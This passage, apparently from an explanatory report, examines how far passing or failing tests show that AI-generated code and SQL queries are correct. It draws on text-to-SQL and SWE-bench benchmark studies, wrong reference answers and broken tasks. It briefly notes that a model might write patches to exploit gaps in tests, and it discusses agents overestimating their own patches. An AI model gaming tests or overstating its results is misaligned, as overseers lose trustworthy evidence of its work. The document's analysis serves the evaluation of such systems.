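Adding tests can make a failure less informative if a program must pass all of them. *CVeDRL* (2026) analyses this rule for generated tests, whose expected values may be wrong and cause correct code to fail. If each test has a 95% chance of having the right expected value, and mistakes in different tests are independent, a correct program passes all ten tests in a suite only 60% of the time. Even if every incorrect program failed the suite, a failing patch in the example would still have an 18% chance of being correct. We would learn more from knowing how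 many tests the patch failed, and which ones, than from a single verdict on the whole suite.

### Why repeated signals count for less

Suppose a patch passes a second test that also accepts 95% of correct patches and 15% of incorrect ones. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives about 40, which would raise the estimate from 35% to 96%. But this is valid only if the results are independent among correct patches and among incorrect ones, and the two tests might miss the same bugs. If 70% of the incorrect patches that passed the first test also pass the second, and correct patches still pass 95% of the time, the second pass has a likelihood ratio of only 1.36 and raises the estimate from 77% to 82%. Passing the same deterministic test again has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change the estimate.

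The British trial of Sally Clark shows how serious this mistake can be. Two of her infant sons had died, and a paediatrician testified that the chance of a sudden infant death in a family like hers was 1 in 8,543. He squared this figure to get about 1 in 73 million for two deaths. Squaring is valid only if the deaths were independent, but genetic or environmental factors can put several children in one family at risk. The jury convicted Clark, and an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

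Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, estimate how much correlation reduces the value of extra tests. If the average correlation between the tests' detections of errors is ρ, then n tests are worth about as much as this number of independent tests:

n_eff ≈ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ. If a single test catches an incorrect program with probability p, the whole suite catches it with probability at most about 1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ). For example, if p is 30% and ρ is 0.2, ten independent tests would catch 97% of incorrect programs, but ten correlated tests catch about 72%, a hundred catch about 82%, and no number catches more than about 83%. The formula is approximate and assumes that p and ρ stay stable as the suite grows. Ma and colleagues found that detection levelled off in the same way when they ran randomly generated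 inputs on incorrect human submissions to programming contests.

Silva and Perera's system avoids counting evidence twice in two ways. It uses each test result for at most one update, and if two tests pass and fail exactly the same programs, it keeps only the one it estimates is more likely to be valid.

Self-assessments have the same problem, since a model asked twice may make the same mistake both times. Kaddour and colleagues combined each model's estimate before seeing a patch with its estimate afterwards. Averaging the two was no better than using the better one alone for any model. Taking the higher estimate raised GPT-5.2-Codex's AUROC from 0.62 to 0.68, but barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's (from 0.64 to 0.65) and slightly lowered Gemini 3 Pro's (from 0.53 to 0.51). With only 100 tasks, these differences could easily be due to chance.

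### How sure is sure enough?

An estimate of 77% does not tell us whether to accept the patch. That also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let A be the cost of accepting an incorrect patch and R the cost of rejecting a correct one, and suppose the right decision costs nothing. If the patch is correct with probability p, accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)A and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is cheaper when:

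p > A / (A + R)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a wrong acceptance is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%, and one pass on the good test is not enough. A second pass raises the estimate to 96% if the tests are independent, which is enough, but only to 82% if they share blind spots as in the example above. Treating correlated tests as independent can therefore lead a user to accept a patch that they should have kept testing.

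In the philosophy of law, Gunther uses expected utility in a similar way to derive how confident a judge must be to find a defendant guilty. For code, the threshold depends on how the code will be used. A wrong query in a company's published accounts may do far more harm than the delay of writing another one, while a mistake in a chart that an analyst will check anyway may do very little. Rejecting an answer also does less harm when the model can quickly try again, which raises the threshold.

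### Why not just combine the evidence?

An estimate of whether generated code or a query is correct should use both runtime results and the model's confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes the principle that confidence in a hypothesis should be proportional to the total evidence for it, and Bayes' rule already combines both kinds of evidence. Ranking runtime results above the model's confidence is a shorthand for cases where one likelihood ratio is so much stronger than the other that the weaker one hardly matters.

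In the example, a patch that fails the good test has a 3.1% chance of being correct. If the reviewer was also highly confident, and that confidence is independent of the test result in the sense above, the chance rises to 3.4%. Cancelling one failure would take 27 such independent claims, and repeated reviews by the same model are unlikely to be independent. The shorthand also helps when nobody has measured how often the model is confident in incorrect patches, because then we do not know how much weight to give its confidence.

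A reviewer's confidence can also outweigh a test result, though. Suppose the hypothetical better reviewer, with a likelihood ratio of 8, is highly confident in a patch, but the patch fails the faulty test, which rejects 30% of correct patches. If the two signals are independent in the same sense, the patch still has a 60% chance of being correct. A user who always trusted the test over the reviewer would reject it.

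## What can a passing run hide?

A passing run can hide any mistake that its inputs don't trigger. It can also hide faults that the test doesn't check for, such as a security hole or code that other developers can't maintain. Better inputs expose many of the untriggered mistakes, but not the faults that the test doesn't check for.

### Inputs, oracles and equivalent queries

Dijkstra objected to testing because there are too many inputs to try. Barr and colleagues survey the oracle problem, which is the separate difficulty of telling a right output from a wrong one. Text-to-SQL benchmarks largely avoid this problem because a correct reference query gives the expected result on any database. Benchmark makers can therefore add a test by building another database, and the value of a pass depends on which databases they choose.

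Ideally, a benchmark would check whether the generated query is equivalent to the reference query, meaning that both return the same result on every valid database with a given schema (the definition of its tables, columns and constraints). Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025) note in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* that equivalence is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can determine it correctly for every pair of queries.

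It is easier to show that two queries differ than to show that they are equivalent. If they differ, a search through larger and larger databases will in principle find one on which they return different results, and that one database proves they differ. The search never ends if the queries are equivalent, because matching results on every database tried so far can't rule out a difference on the next one.

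### The orders table with one row missing

The visible test for the March question used the orders table without row 2:

| id | customer_id | month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 |
| 3 | B | 3 |
| 4 | C | 4 |

Query 2, with COUNT(*), and Query 3, with COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id), both return 2 on this table. A benchmark that used this table as its database would mark Query 2 correct, and rerunning the query would give the same false pass.

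The two queries return different numbers only if a customer has more than one March order, or if a March row has no customer_id, because COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) skips missing values. A table with only two rows, both March orders from the same customer, would reveal the bug, but a table with a million orders would not if every March order came from a different customer.

This also happens on real benchmarks. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) reports a generated query that left out a required DISTINCT but passed because the benchmark's database had no duplicate values. In another case, a language model that judged queries partly by their results accepted a query that wrongly removed duplicates, because the query returned the same rows as the correct version.

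*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a case much like the orders example, from BIRD, a benchmark of questions about databases from fields such as healthcare and sports. The question asks how many male patients with Behcet disease, tested between 1995 and 1997, did not stay in hospital. The reference query counts a patient once for each examination, while the generated query counts each patient once. Both return 2 on BIRD's database. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both queries defensible, since the hospital might want to know its workload or the number of people it treated, but the matching results hid this ambiguity in the question.

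### How execution accuracy works

Execution accuracy is the average, over all questions, of a score that compares the results of the generated query P and the reference query Q on a test database D:

EX(P, Q, D) = 1 if P(D) and Q(D) contain the same rows, and 0 otherwise

Spider and BIRD, two widely used benchmarks, each test a query on only one version of its database, according to Renggli and colleagues.

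The rule for comparing results can also cause false passes. BIRD compares sets of rows, so it ignores duplicates. Suppose a user asks for a list of the different customers who ordered in March, and customer A ordered twice and B once. A query without DISTINCT returns A, A, B, and a query with it returns A, B. These are the same set, as they would be on any database, so no test data can expose the mistake. A missing DISTINCT inside a count is easier to catch, because duplicates change the number returned.

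A stricter rule that compared duplicates exactly would cause false failures instead. In Spider's test set, 151 reference queries use DISTINCT, but Renggli and colleagues found that few of the corresponding questions explicitly ask for unique results. The stricter rule would reject reasonable answers to the others.

Sparse test data can let an incorrect query pass under any rule. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query that should select employees with salaries above 50,000 but leaves out that condition. The query still passes if all the relevant employees in the test database earn more than that.

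Empty results are even less informative, because very different queries can all return nothing. The orders table has no purchases in May, so a correct query for May's customers, with the condition `month = 5`, returns no rows. A query that filters on the wrong column, with the condition `id = 5`, also returns no rows, so it passes.

### Running queries on several databases

A benchmark can reduce false passes by running each query on several databases designed to expose mistakes. Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, built such databases for Spider. They started by imitating mistakes a model might make, changing one detail of each reference query at a time, for example by replacing a column, turning ≥ into >, adding 1 to a number or deleting part of the query. This produced an average of 94 "neighbor" queries per reference query,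 most of them wrong in a small way.

They then generated random databases that respected the schema's data types and the links between its tables. To make near misses likely, they added values from the reference query and close variants of those values. If the query asked for people aged at least 34, for example, the data would include people aged 34 and 35. They kept a database only if the reference query and one of its neighbors returned different results on it but the same results on every database already kept.

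Deleting DISTINCT from the reference query for the March question gives COUNT(customer_id). Both queries return the same answer on the shortened orders table, so Zhong and colleagues' method would search for another database in which a customer ordered twice in March. Query 2 would also return a wrong answer on that database, even though whoever built it had not seen Query 2.

On Spider's original databases, 5% of the neighbors returned the same results as their reference queries. When the method could choose from 1,000 random databases per schema, less than 1% still did, and many of those were equivalent to the reference query. The final suite had an average of 42 databases per question.

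Zhong and colleagues used the suite to check answers from 21 systems to Spider's 1,034 development questions. On average, 6.5% of a system's answers passed on the original database but failed on the suite. The worst system's rate was 9.0% in their table but 8% in their text. False passes become more common as queries become more complex, averaging 11.0% on the hardest questions.

The suite could still accept wrong queries. To check, the researchers examined 100 queries that the suite had accepted but Spider's official metric had rejected. That metric compares the parts of the queries instead of their results. All 100 queries were equivalent to the reference queries. This is good evidence that false passes were rare in this group, but if 3% of the group were wrong, about one in twenty samples of this size would still contain no errors.

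Some mistakes are also hard for random data to trigger. One reference query counts dogs younger than the average age. A query that also includes dogs of exactly average age gives the same answer unless the data contains such a dog, and the suite had none. Zhong and colleagues did not see models make mistakes that only such extreme cases would expose, but they warned that this could change once researchers started to optimize for their metric.

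*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026), a newer method, uses a language model to create data from the question and the schema, without access to the reference query. Another step checks the data for broken links between tables and a lack of variety, and triggers a new version if it finds problems. A generated query then has to match the reference query on both the original database and the new one.

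This requirement lowered the scores of five systems on BIRD by roughly 5 to 9 points. The largest drop was on the 135 SQLite questions in Spider 2.0, a benchmark with larger business databases. GPT 5.4 fell from 40.0% to 25.9% there because 19 of its 54 passing queries failed on the added database. However, the reference query returned an empty result on about a fifth of the databases generated for BIRD and Spider 2.0, so many wrong queries could still pass on those databases.

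*Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (2026) edits copies of an existing database, making one change in each to target a particular kind of mistake. It uses a question only if some of the changes alter the right answer and others don't. Copies that alter the answer expose a query that returns a fixed number, and the other copies can expose a query that responds to irrelevant data.

### Searching for a database that separates two queries

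An equivalence checker searches directly for a database that exposes a mistake, instead of generating databases that may or may not expose one. SpotIt does this with an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. SpotIt first limits the number of rows in each table, because a search over tables of any size might never end.

One SpotIt example compares a query for rows with id > 1 with a query for rows with id > 2. If the table has one row with id x, the first query returns that row when x > 1 and the second when x > 2. The solver looks for an x that makes the results differ and finds x = 2. SpotIt then runs both queries on that one-row table in a real database system, in case the formula misrepresented some detail of SQL.

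The row limit affects which differences a checker can find. If every order must have a customer, COUNT(*) and COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) agree on every table with at most one row, so a checker with a limit of one would report no difference between Query 2 and Query 3. With a limit of two, it could find the table in which customer A has both March orders. When Klopfenstein and colleagues varied the limit for one system, they found many more differences with two rows than with one, but few more with limits above three.

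Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt, with a limit of five rows, to queries from ten leading systems that had passed BIRD's ordinary test. Accuracy on the 1,533 questions fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points in their results, although their introduction gives 11.3 to 14.2. The top-ranked system, CSC-32B, fell from 71.3% to 58.8%. They then also tested each system's queries on the separating databases found for the other systems, which lowered CSC-32B's score to 57.8% and its rank to fourth. For each system, SpotIt found separating databases in under four seconds on average.

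These drops overstate the number of wrong queries that had passed. Of CSC-32B's passing queries, 207 differed from the reference query on some database. Klopfenstein and colleagues inspected a random sample of 50 differences and judged the generated query wrong in 26% of them. In another 10% the question was ambiguous, and in most of the rest the reference query was faulty. If the sample is representative, about 54 of the 207 queries were wrong, which would lower CSC-32B's accuracy by about 3.5 points rather than 13.5. The drops that Habibollah and Rafiei found may also be overstated, because they too treated the reference query as correct.

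If SpotIt finds no difference, the queries may still not be equivalent. They may differ only on larger tables, the search may run out of time, or a query may use a feature that SpotIt cannot handle. SpotIt could handle at least 93% of the passing queries on BIRD, but only 51% of GPT-5's passing queries on Spider 2.0. It still found differences in 8 of GPT-5's 57 passing queries there.

*Bound to be Complete* (2026) describes an improved checker that either finds a database on which two queries give different results or concludes that the queries are equivalent, and tests it on 997 pairs of queries derived from Spider. Because equivalence is undecidable in general, no checker can do this correctly for all of SQL. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (2026) describes a later version of SpotIt that lets users restrict the search to databases that make sense for their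 business. Without such limits, a checker might reject a useful query because of data that could never occur, such as a delivery date before the order date.

### Adding tests for programs

Researchers have used the same idea for general-purpose code, with test inputs in place of databases. An early example, EvalPlus, produced the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ test sets that Rathnasuriya and Yang used. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes EvalPlus as combining language models with type-aware mutation. Type-aware mutation changes an existing input into a new one that is still valid, for example by turning a list of numbers into another list of numbers.

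Suppose a program has to check whether any two numbers in a list differ by less than 0.5. A faulty program that compares only neighboring numbers gives the right answer for [1.0, 1.2, 5.0] because the close pair is adjacent. If a mutation reorders the list to [1.0, 5.0, 1.2], the program misses the pair and fails.

Extra tests can expose only the mistakes they trigger, and Ma and colleagues' work on correlated tests showed that each further test of the same kind adds less. A single function is also much easier to test thoroughly than a repository, where a patch can break code its author never looked at.

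### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real issues (bug reports or change requests) in Python projects. For each task, it runs the test files that the project's developers modified when they fixed the issue. These files usually test the reported problem, but a patch could break something that only the project's many other test files check.

Wang and colleagues studied patches that had passed for three systems: CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands. They first ran every available test file in each project, ignoring tests of code formatting. They repeated the relevant tests 20 times with the developers' patch to exclude tests that fail at random. They also compared the behaviour of each patch, including those that had failed the full suite, with that of the developers' patch for the same task, the reference patch.

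| System | Patches counted as correct | Failed the full developer suite | Behaved differently from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeStory | 311 | 26 | 91 |
| LearnByInteract | 301 | 23 | 97 |
| OpenHands | 265 | 19 | 72 |
| Total | 877 | 68 (7.8%) | 260 (29.6%) |

Running the full developer test suite lowered the systems' success rates by an average of 4.5 percentage points. In one Django task, for example, CodeStory's patch changed how the software encodes session data. It passed the official tests but failed another developer test because the existing decoding function could no longer read the data.

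The researchers built a tool called PatchDiff to find the differences in the last column. It finds functions that lead to the changed code and that existing tests call directly. It then prompts GPT-4o-mini with both patches to write a test that one patch passes and the other fails. PatchDiff runs each new test 20 times with each patch and discards tests with unstable results. Of the 260 patches that behaved differently, 215 had passed the full developer suite.

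One of CodeStory's patches shows how this can happen. The issue concerned SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When a user switched off automatic evaluation and created the point (1, 2), SymPy crashed and complained about imaginary coordinates, although neither number was imaginary. In simplified form, the original check and the two patches look like this:

```python
# Original check
if any(im(c) for c in coords):
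    reject_point()

# CodeStory's patch
if evaluate and any(im(c) for c in coords):
    reject_point()

# Developers' patch
if any(im(c).is_zero is False for c in coords):
    reject_point()
```

The function `im(c)` gives the imaginary part of a coordinate. For a real number this is zero, which Python treats as false, so the check should accept the point. But with evaluation switched off, `im(c)` returns an object that Python always treats as true, so the check rejects every point. The developers fixed this by explicitly testing whether the imaginary part is zero.

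CodeStory's patch skips the check when evaluation is off. The valid point (1, 2) no longer causes a crash, so the patch passes the official tests. PatchDiff generated a test that tries to create a point with an imaginary coordinate while evaluation is off. The developers' version correctly raises an error, but CodeStory's version creates the invalid point.

A patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 (28.6%) certainly incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

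Half of the 22 incorrect patches solved the reported problem but broke something else, as in the SymPy example. Six fixed the problem for only some inputs, and three included unrelated changes that caused errors. The other two contained plain coding mistakes in code that the tests never ran. One of these tried to catch an error type that the code had not defined. Python looks up that name only when an error occurs, so the code ran normally during the tests.

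The 51 undecided cases show how much an issue can omit. One issue described a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library, when a user saved a figure to a file. CodeStory's patch prevents the crash, but the figure no longer has its drawing surface after the user reloads it. The developers' patch keeps the drawing surface available. The issue didn't specify which behaviour the user needed.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong. They assume that the 28.6% rate applies to all 260 patches that behaved differently, and add 23 patches that failed the full developer suite but that PatchDiff had not flagged. These errors inflated the systems' success rates by 6.2 points according to the abstract, but by 6.4 according to the introduction and results. The paper's counts give about 6.5, so 6.4 seems more accurate. If all the undecided patches were also wrong, about 31%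 of passing patches would be wrong.

We can use these numbers to estimate how strongly a pass on SWE-bench Verified indicated that a patch was correct. The three systems made 1,500 attempts. If the 623 attempts that did not pass were all incorrect, along with 11% of those that did, the tests passed about 13% of incorrect attempts. A pass would then multiply the odds of correctness by about 7. If the undecided patches were also wrong, the tests passed about 30% of incorrect attempts, and a pass would multiply the odds by only about 3. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on unwritten requirements.

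Running the full developer test suite is an easy improvement, but it would have caught only 11 of the 22 patches that the researchers judged certainly wrong. False passes are a bigger problem when a system keeps generating patches until one passes, because each attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to pass. A model may even write patches specifically to exploit gaps in the tests.

### Speed, security and maintainability

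Golatkar and colleagues' proof means that functional tests cannot score a fast program higher than a slow one with the same outputs. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a query that counts cars with more than 150 horsepower but also joins the table of cars to a table of car names that it doesn't need. The count is right, but the join makes the query slower. Testing the query on more databases would not expose this fault, because the query is equivalent to the reference. To catch it, a benchmark has to measure running time as well, as BIRD does with a separate score for the efficiency of correct queries.

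Security needs its own tests because attackers choose inputs that ordinary users would not. Suppose a program looks up a customer by pasting the name from a web form directly into an SQL query. It works for every ordinary name in a functional test, but an attacker can type SQL instead of a name and make the database reveal other customers' records. Siddiq and colleagues therefore tested whether their generated programs resisted attacks as well as whether they functioned normally.

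Maintainability is harder to test automatically. A patch can produce the right output and still repeat code that already exists elsewhere, ignore the project's conventions or make later changes difficult. Review by the project's maintainers is a better check for these problems than a functional test.

### Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers are the developers who decide which changes a project accepts. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches.

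METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it into the project's code. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* puts the rejection rate for passing patches at half to two-thirds, depending on the model.

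This rate is much higher than the 11% of passing patches that Wang and colleagues estimated to be wrong. The two studies cover different systems and projects, and they also measure different things. A maintainer can reject a working patch because its code is hard to read or doesn't fit the project. METR's result therefore shows that a pass is weak evidence that a patch is ready to use, but not that half of the passing patches give wrong outputs.

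METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to feedback. Maintainers often ask for changes before accepting a patch, and an agent might be able to make them. The agents dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025, so newer ones may do better on the first attempt.

Records of real pull requests are harder to interpret than METR's experiment, because maintainers reject code for many reasons. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 bug fixes from five coding agents. Among those that maintainers did not accept, failing tests and incomplete fixes were common, but so were problems with timing and workflow. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI output. Some contained incorrect fixes or did not build. Others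 broke a project's rules on AI or went to maintainers who refuse AI-written code on principle. In most cases the maintainers closed the pull request without comment or review, so it is hard to tell from the closure alone whether the code was wrong.

An accepted patch can also be a poor one. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) studies AI-written changes to build code, the scripts that turn a project's source files into working software. Developers accepted 238 of 387 pull requests, usually as soon as the automated checks had passed and without changing anything. Many developers evidently treat a pass as sufficient for build changes. The paper still recommends careful review, because some of the changes could introduce maintainability problems that the automated checks do not detect.

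## When is a failure the checker's fault?

A failed check is evidence against a program only if a correct program would have passed it. Suppose a benchmark's reference answer to the March question were Query 2, the one with COUNT(*). The expected result would then be 3, and Query 3, which correctly returns 2, would fail every time it ran.

False failures have six main causes, and each could make Query 3 fail.

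| Cause | How Query 3 could fail |
|---|---|
| Wrong expected answer | The reference query counts orders instead of customers, so the expected answer is 3. |
| Test stricter than the request | The test requires a result column called `customer_count`, a name that the question never mentions. |
| Ambiguous request | "March" could be the calendar month or the shop's accounting month, and the author meant the accounting month. |
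| Unstable test | Another test adds orders to the same table at the same time, so the right answer varies from run to run. |
| Broken environment | The database did not load, so every query returns an error. |
| Faulty validator | The software that checks the format of submissions refuses the query because it ends with a semicolon. |

These causes can overlap. A test is often stricter than the request because whoever wrote the request left something out.

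### Wrong reference answers

*Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) found errors in more than half of the examples it audited from two text-to-SQL benchmarks. In BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD, 263 of the 498 examples had errors (52.8%). Spider 2.0-Snow, the version of Spider 2.0 that runs on the cloud database Snowflake, had published reference queries for only 121 of its 547 questions, and 76 of those 121 examples had errors (62.8%). Its makers updated the reference queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the current rate may differ.

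The most common problem, in about 58% of the faulty examples on each benchmark, was a reference query based on a misreading of the data or the schema. In other examples, the query did not match the question, the question was ambiguous, or the annotators misunderstood the subject.

A reference query can be wrong because the annotators misunderstood the question. One BIRD question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. The annotators added a note that this means "K-12", and their reference query ranks schools by K-12 enrollment, which includes kindergarten. A query that correctly leaves out kindergarten pupils will fail if that changes which school comes first, while a query that follows the note will pass.

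In Spider 2.0-Snow, one question asks for the weather in July 2019 within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5. Snowflake's ST_POINT function takes the longitude first, but the reference query contains `ST_POINT(26.75, 51.5)`. It therefore searches around a point in north-western Ukraine instead of one in the Persian Gulf. The query runs without an error, so the mistake is easy to miss. The checker would fail a query with the coordinates in the right order, unless both searches found nothing.

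### Running queries to audit the reference answer

Jin and Zhu found many of these errors with a reviewing agent built on OpenAI's o3 model. The agent receives the question, any notes, the reference query and the schema. It writes a small query to test one aspect of the reference query, runs it on the database, and uses the result to decide what to check next. After at most 30 rounds, it writes a report with a verdict and, if it found an error, a corrected query.

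One BIRD question asks what percentage of the cards without power in a card game are in French. The database lists each card once in one table and has a separate row for each of its translations in another. The agent ran queries that established the following:

1. There are 31,053 cards without power.
2. Joining them to their translations produces 128,569 rows.
3. Of the 31,053 cards, 14,892 have a French translation.
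4. The reference query returns 12.98%.
5. The share of cards with a French translation is 14,892 / 31,053, or 47.96%.

The reference query counted each card once for every language, which made the total far too large. Query 2 makes the same kind of mistake by counting each customer once for every order.

Execution established the counts, but people had to decide whether the question was about cards or translations. Two of the researchers independently checked every report that alleged an error or an ambiguity, and all four discussed any disagreement. They confirmed 228 of the 274 BIRD examples that the agent had flagged (83%) and 70 of the 79 from Spider 2.0-Snow (89%). The agent also missed 23 of the 161 faulty examples that a team at Arcwise had found in an earlier human audit. It is still a cheap way to choose which examples experts should review, at $0.44 per example on BIRD and $1.11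 on Spider 2.0-Snow.

### How corrections changed the rankings

To see how much the errors mattered, Jin and Zhu randomly drew 100 of BIRD's 1,534 development questions and corrected the 48 examples in which they found problems. For six questions, they also changed the data so that wrong queries would no longer return the right answer by chance. They then ran 16 open-source systems on the original and corrected versions.

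| System | Original accuracy | Corrected accuracy | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 62% | 81% | 7th to joint 1st |
| MAC-SQL | 58% | 75% | 14th to 5th |
| GSR | 66% | 68% | 4th to 13th |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% | 69% | 2nd to 11th |
| Contextual-SQL | 73% | 71% | 1st to 7th |

Ranks changed by five places on average and by nine at most. Some of this movement means little because many systems started with nearly the same score. GSR, for example, answered two more questions correctly but fell nine places because most other systems improved more. CHESS gained 19 points, a much more meaningful change.

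On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's failures into passes and 8.0 of its passes into failures. Not all of the 16.4 were false failures, because the systems also had clearer questions to answer the second time. The best evidence of false failures comes from 12 questions that CHESS failed at first and passed after the researchers corrected only the reference query. In 11 of these, its original query already matched the corrected reference.

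Five of those 12 reference queries lacked a DISTINCT inside a count. On two of the five questions, a system called SFT CodeS-15B made the same mistake as the annotators and passed. The same wrong reference answers caused another system's correct queries to fail.

### Requests with more than one right answer

A single reference answer can also be too narrow. Renggli and colleagues give the example of a request to list the names of all the people in a table. A query could return first names only, first and last names in separate columns, or full names in one column. A request for the oldest person's first name has a similar problem if two people are tied for oldest.

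The schema can hide an ambiguity too. In another of their examples, the user wants the first names of inactive people, and the table has a single-character column called `active` that stores T for true, F for false and S for suspended. The condition `active != 'T'` includes suspended people, while `active = 'F'` leaves them out. Someone who saw only the schema could not know these values.

Rewriting the questions does not always help. The Spider 2.0 team reworded 71 of the 121 questions in July 2025 to make them less ambiguous. Jin and Zhu found that this reduced the share of faulty examples only from 66.1% to 62.8% and introduced new errors into six examples. One reworded question asks for a percentage of motorcyclist deaths but gives a formula that divides deaths by collisions, so the result can exceed 100% if some collisions kill several people.

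### Tests stricter than the request

For seven Spider 2.0-Snow questions, the evaluator rejects any answer that leaves quotation marks in the output. This requirement isn't stated in the questions, so a model has to guess it.

Tests for repository patches often have similar hidden requirements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The reviewers found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, which made the tasks extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

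In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type hints in its diagrams. The project's developers happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before any test of its behaviour runs.

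In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests covered features that the description left out. One SymPy task describes a single fault in a function that solves equations in modular arithmetic, the missing solution x = 0. The developers' pull request had fixed three issues with this function, and the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

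The 59.4% rate applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI selected from those a strong model often failed. A test that rejects correct patches makes such failures more likely. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified would be faulty. The true share is probably higher, but how much higher cannot be determined from this audit.

An overly strict test can favour a model that saw the reference patch during training over one that writes a different but correct patch. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task use a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

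Running tests on solutions already accepted as correct can expose faulty tests. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) did this in *Large Language Monkeys* for CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one solution listed as correct failed the tests. Some tests accepted only one output when the problem allowed several. Others used inputs that the problem ruled out, such as zero where the number had to be positive.

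### Could broken tests explain the overconfidence gap?

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to 8 July, five months after the recommendation.

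This audit began with an automated filter that used the instructions, the tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had agents that could run the tests investigate each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which gave a count of 249 broken tasks (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so both counts may be too low.

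Kaddour and colleagues found that agents overestimate their own patches, but they drew their 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, the audited benchmark, so some of the failures they counted may have been correct patches. The table compares the measured success rates with two estimates that both assume 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and no patch passed on any of those 30.

| Model | Measured success | If agents solved broken and sound tasks equally often | If every broken task hid a success | Predicted success |
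|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 50% | 65% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 31% | 52% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 39% | 57% | 61% |

If every broken task had caused a correct solution to be marked as a failure, correcting those results would shrink the gap between predicted and measured success from 38 to 8 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 55 to 25 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 34 to 4 for Claude Opus 4.5. With the engineers' higher rate of broken tasks, 34.1%, the gap for Claude Opus 4.5 would disappear.

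But this bound is extreme because it assumes that GPT-5.2-Codex solved all 30 broken tasks and only 35 of the 70 sound ones. OpenAI also counts a task as broken if its tests are weak enough to let incomplete patches pass. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Strengthening these tests would lower the measured success rates. Other tasks have misleading instructions, which can lead an agent to write a patch that really is wrong.

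More plausibly, agents solved broken and sound tasks about equally often, in which case all three models would still be overconfident by more than 20 points. The number of broken tasks is also uncertain, since a random sample of 100 could easily contain anywhere from 22 to 38 of them.

False failures could also make the reviewers seem worse at telling good patches from bad ones, because a reviewer who rightly trusted a rejected patch would count as wrong. We can estimate this effect at the same extreme. Of GPT-5.2-Codex's 65 measured failures, 30 would really be successes. If reviewers scored these patches like other correct patches, they would rank a measured success above one of them only half the time. The measured AUROC of 0.58 would then be a weighted average of 0.5 and the true value A:

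0.58 = (35/65) × A + (30/65) × 0.5

This gives an A of about 0.65. The same calculation raises Gemini 3 Pro's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.52 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.55 to 0.58. In the extreme case, broken tasks could explain most of the overconfidence of two models, but not why all three ranked the patches so poorly.

### Unstable tests

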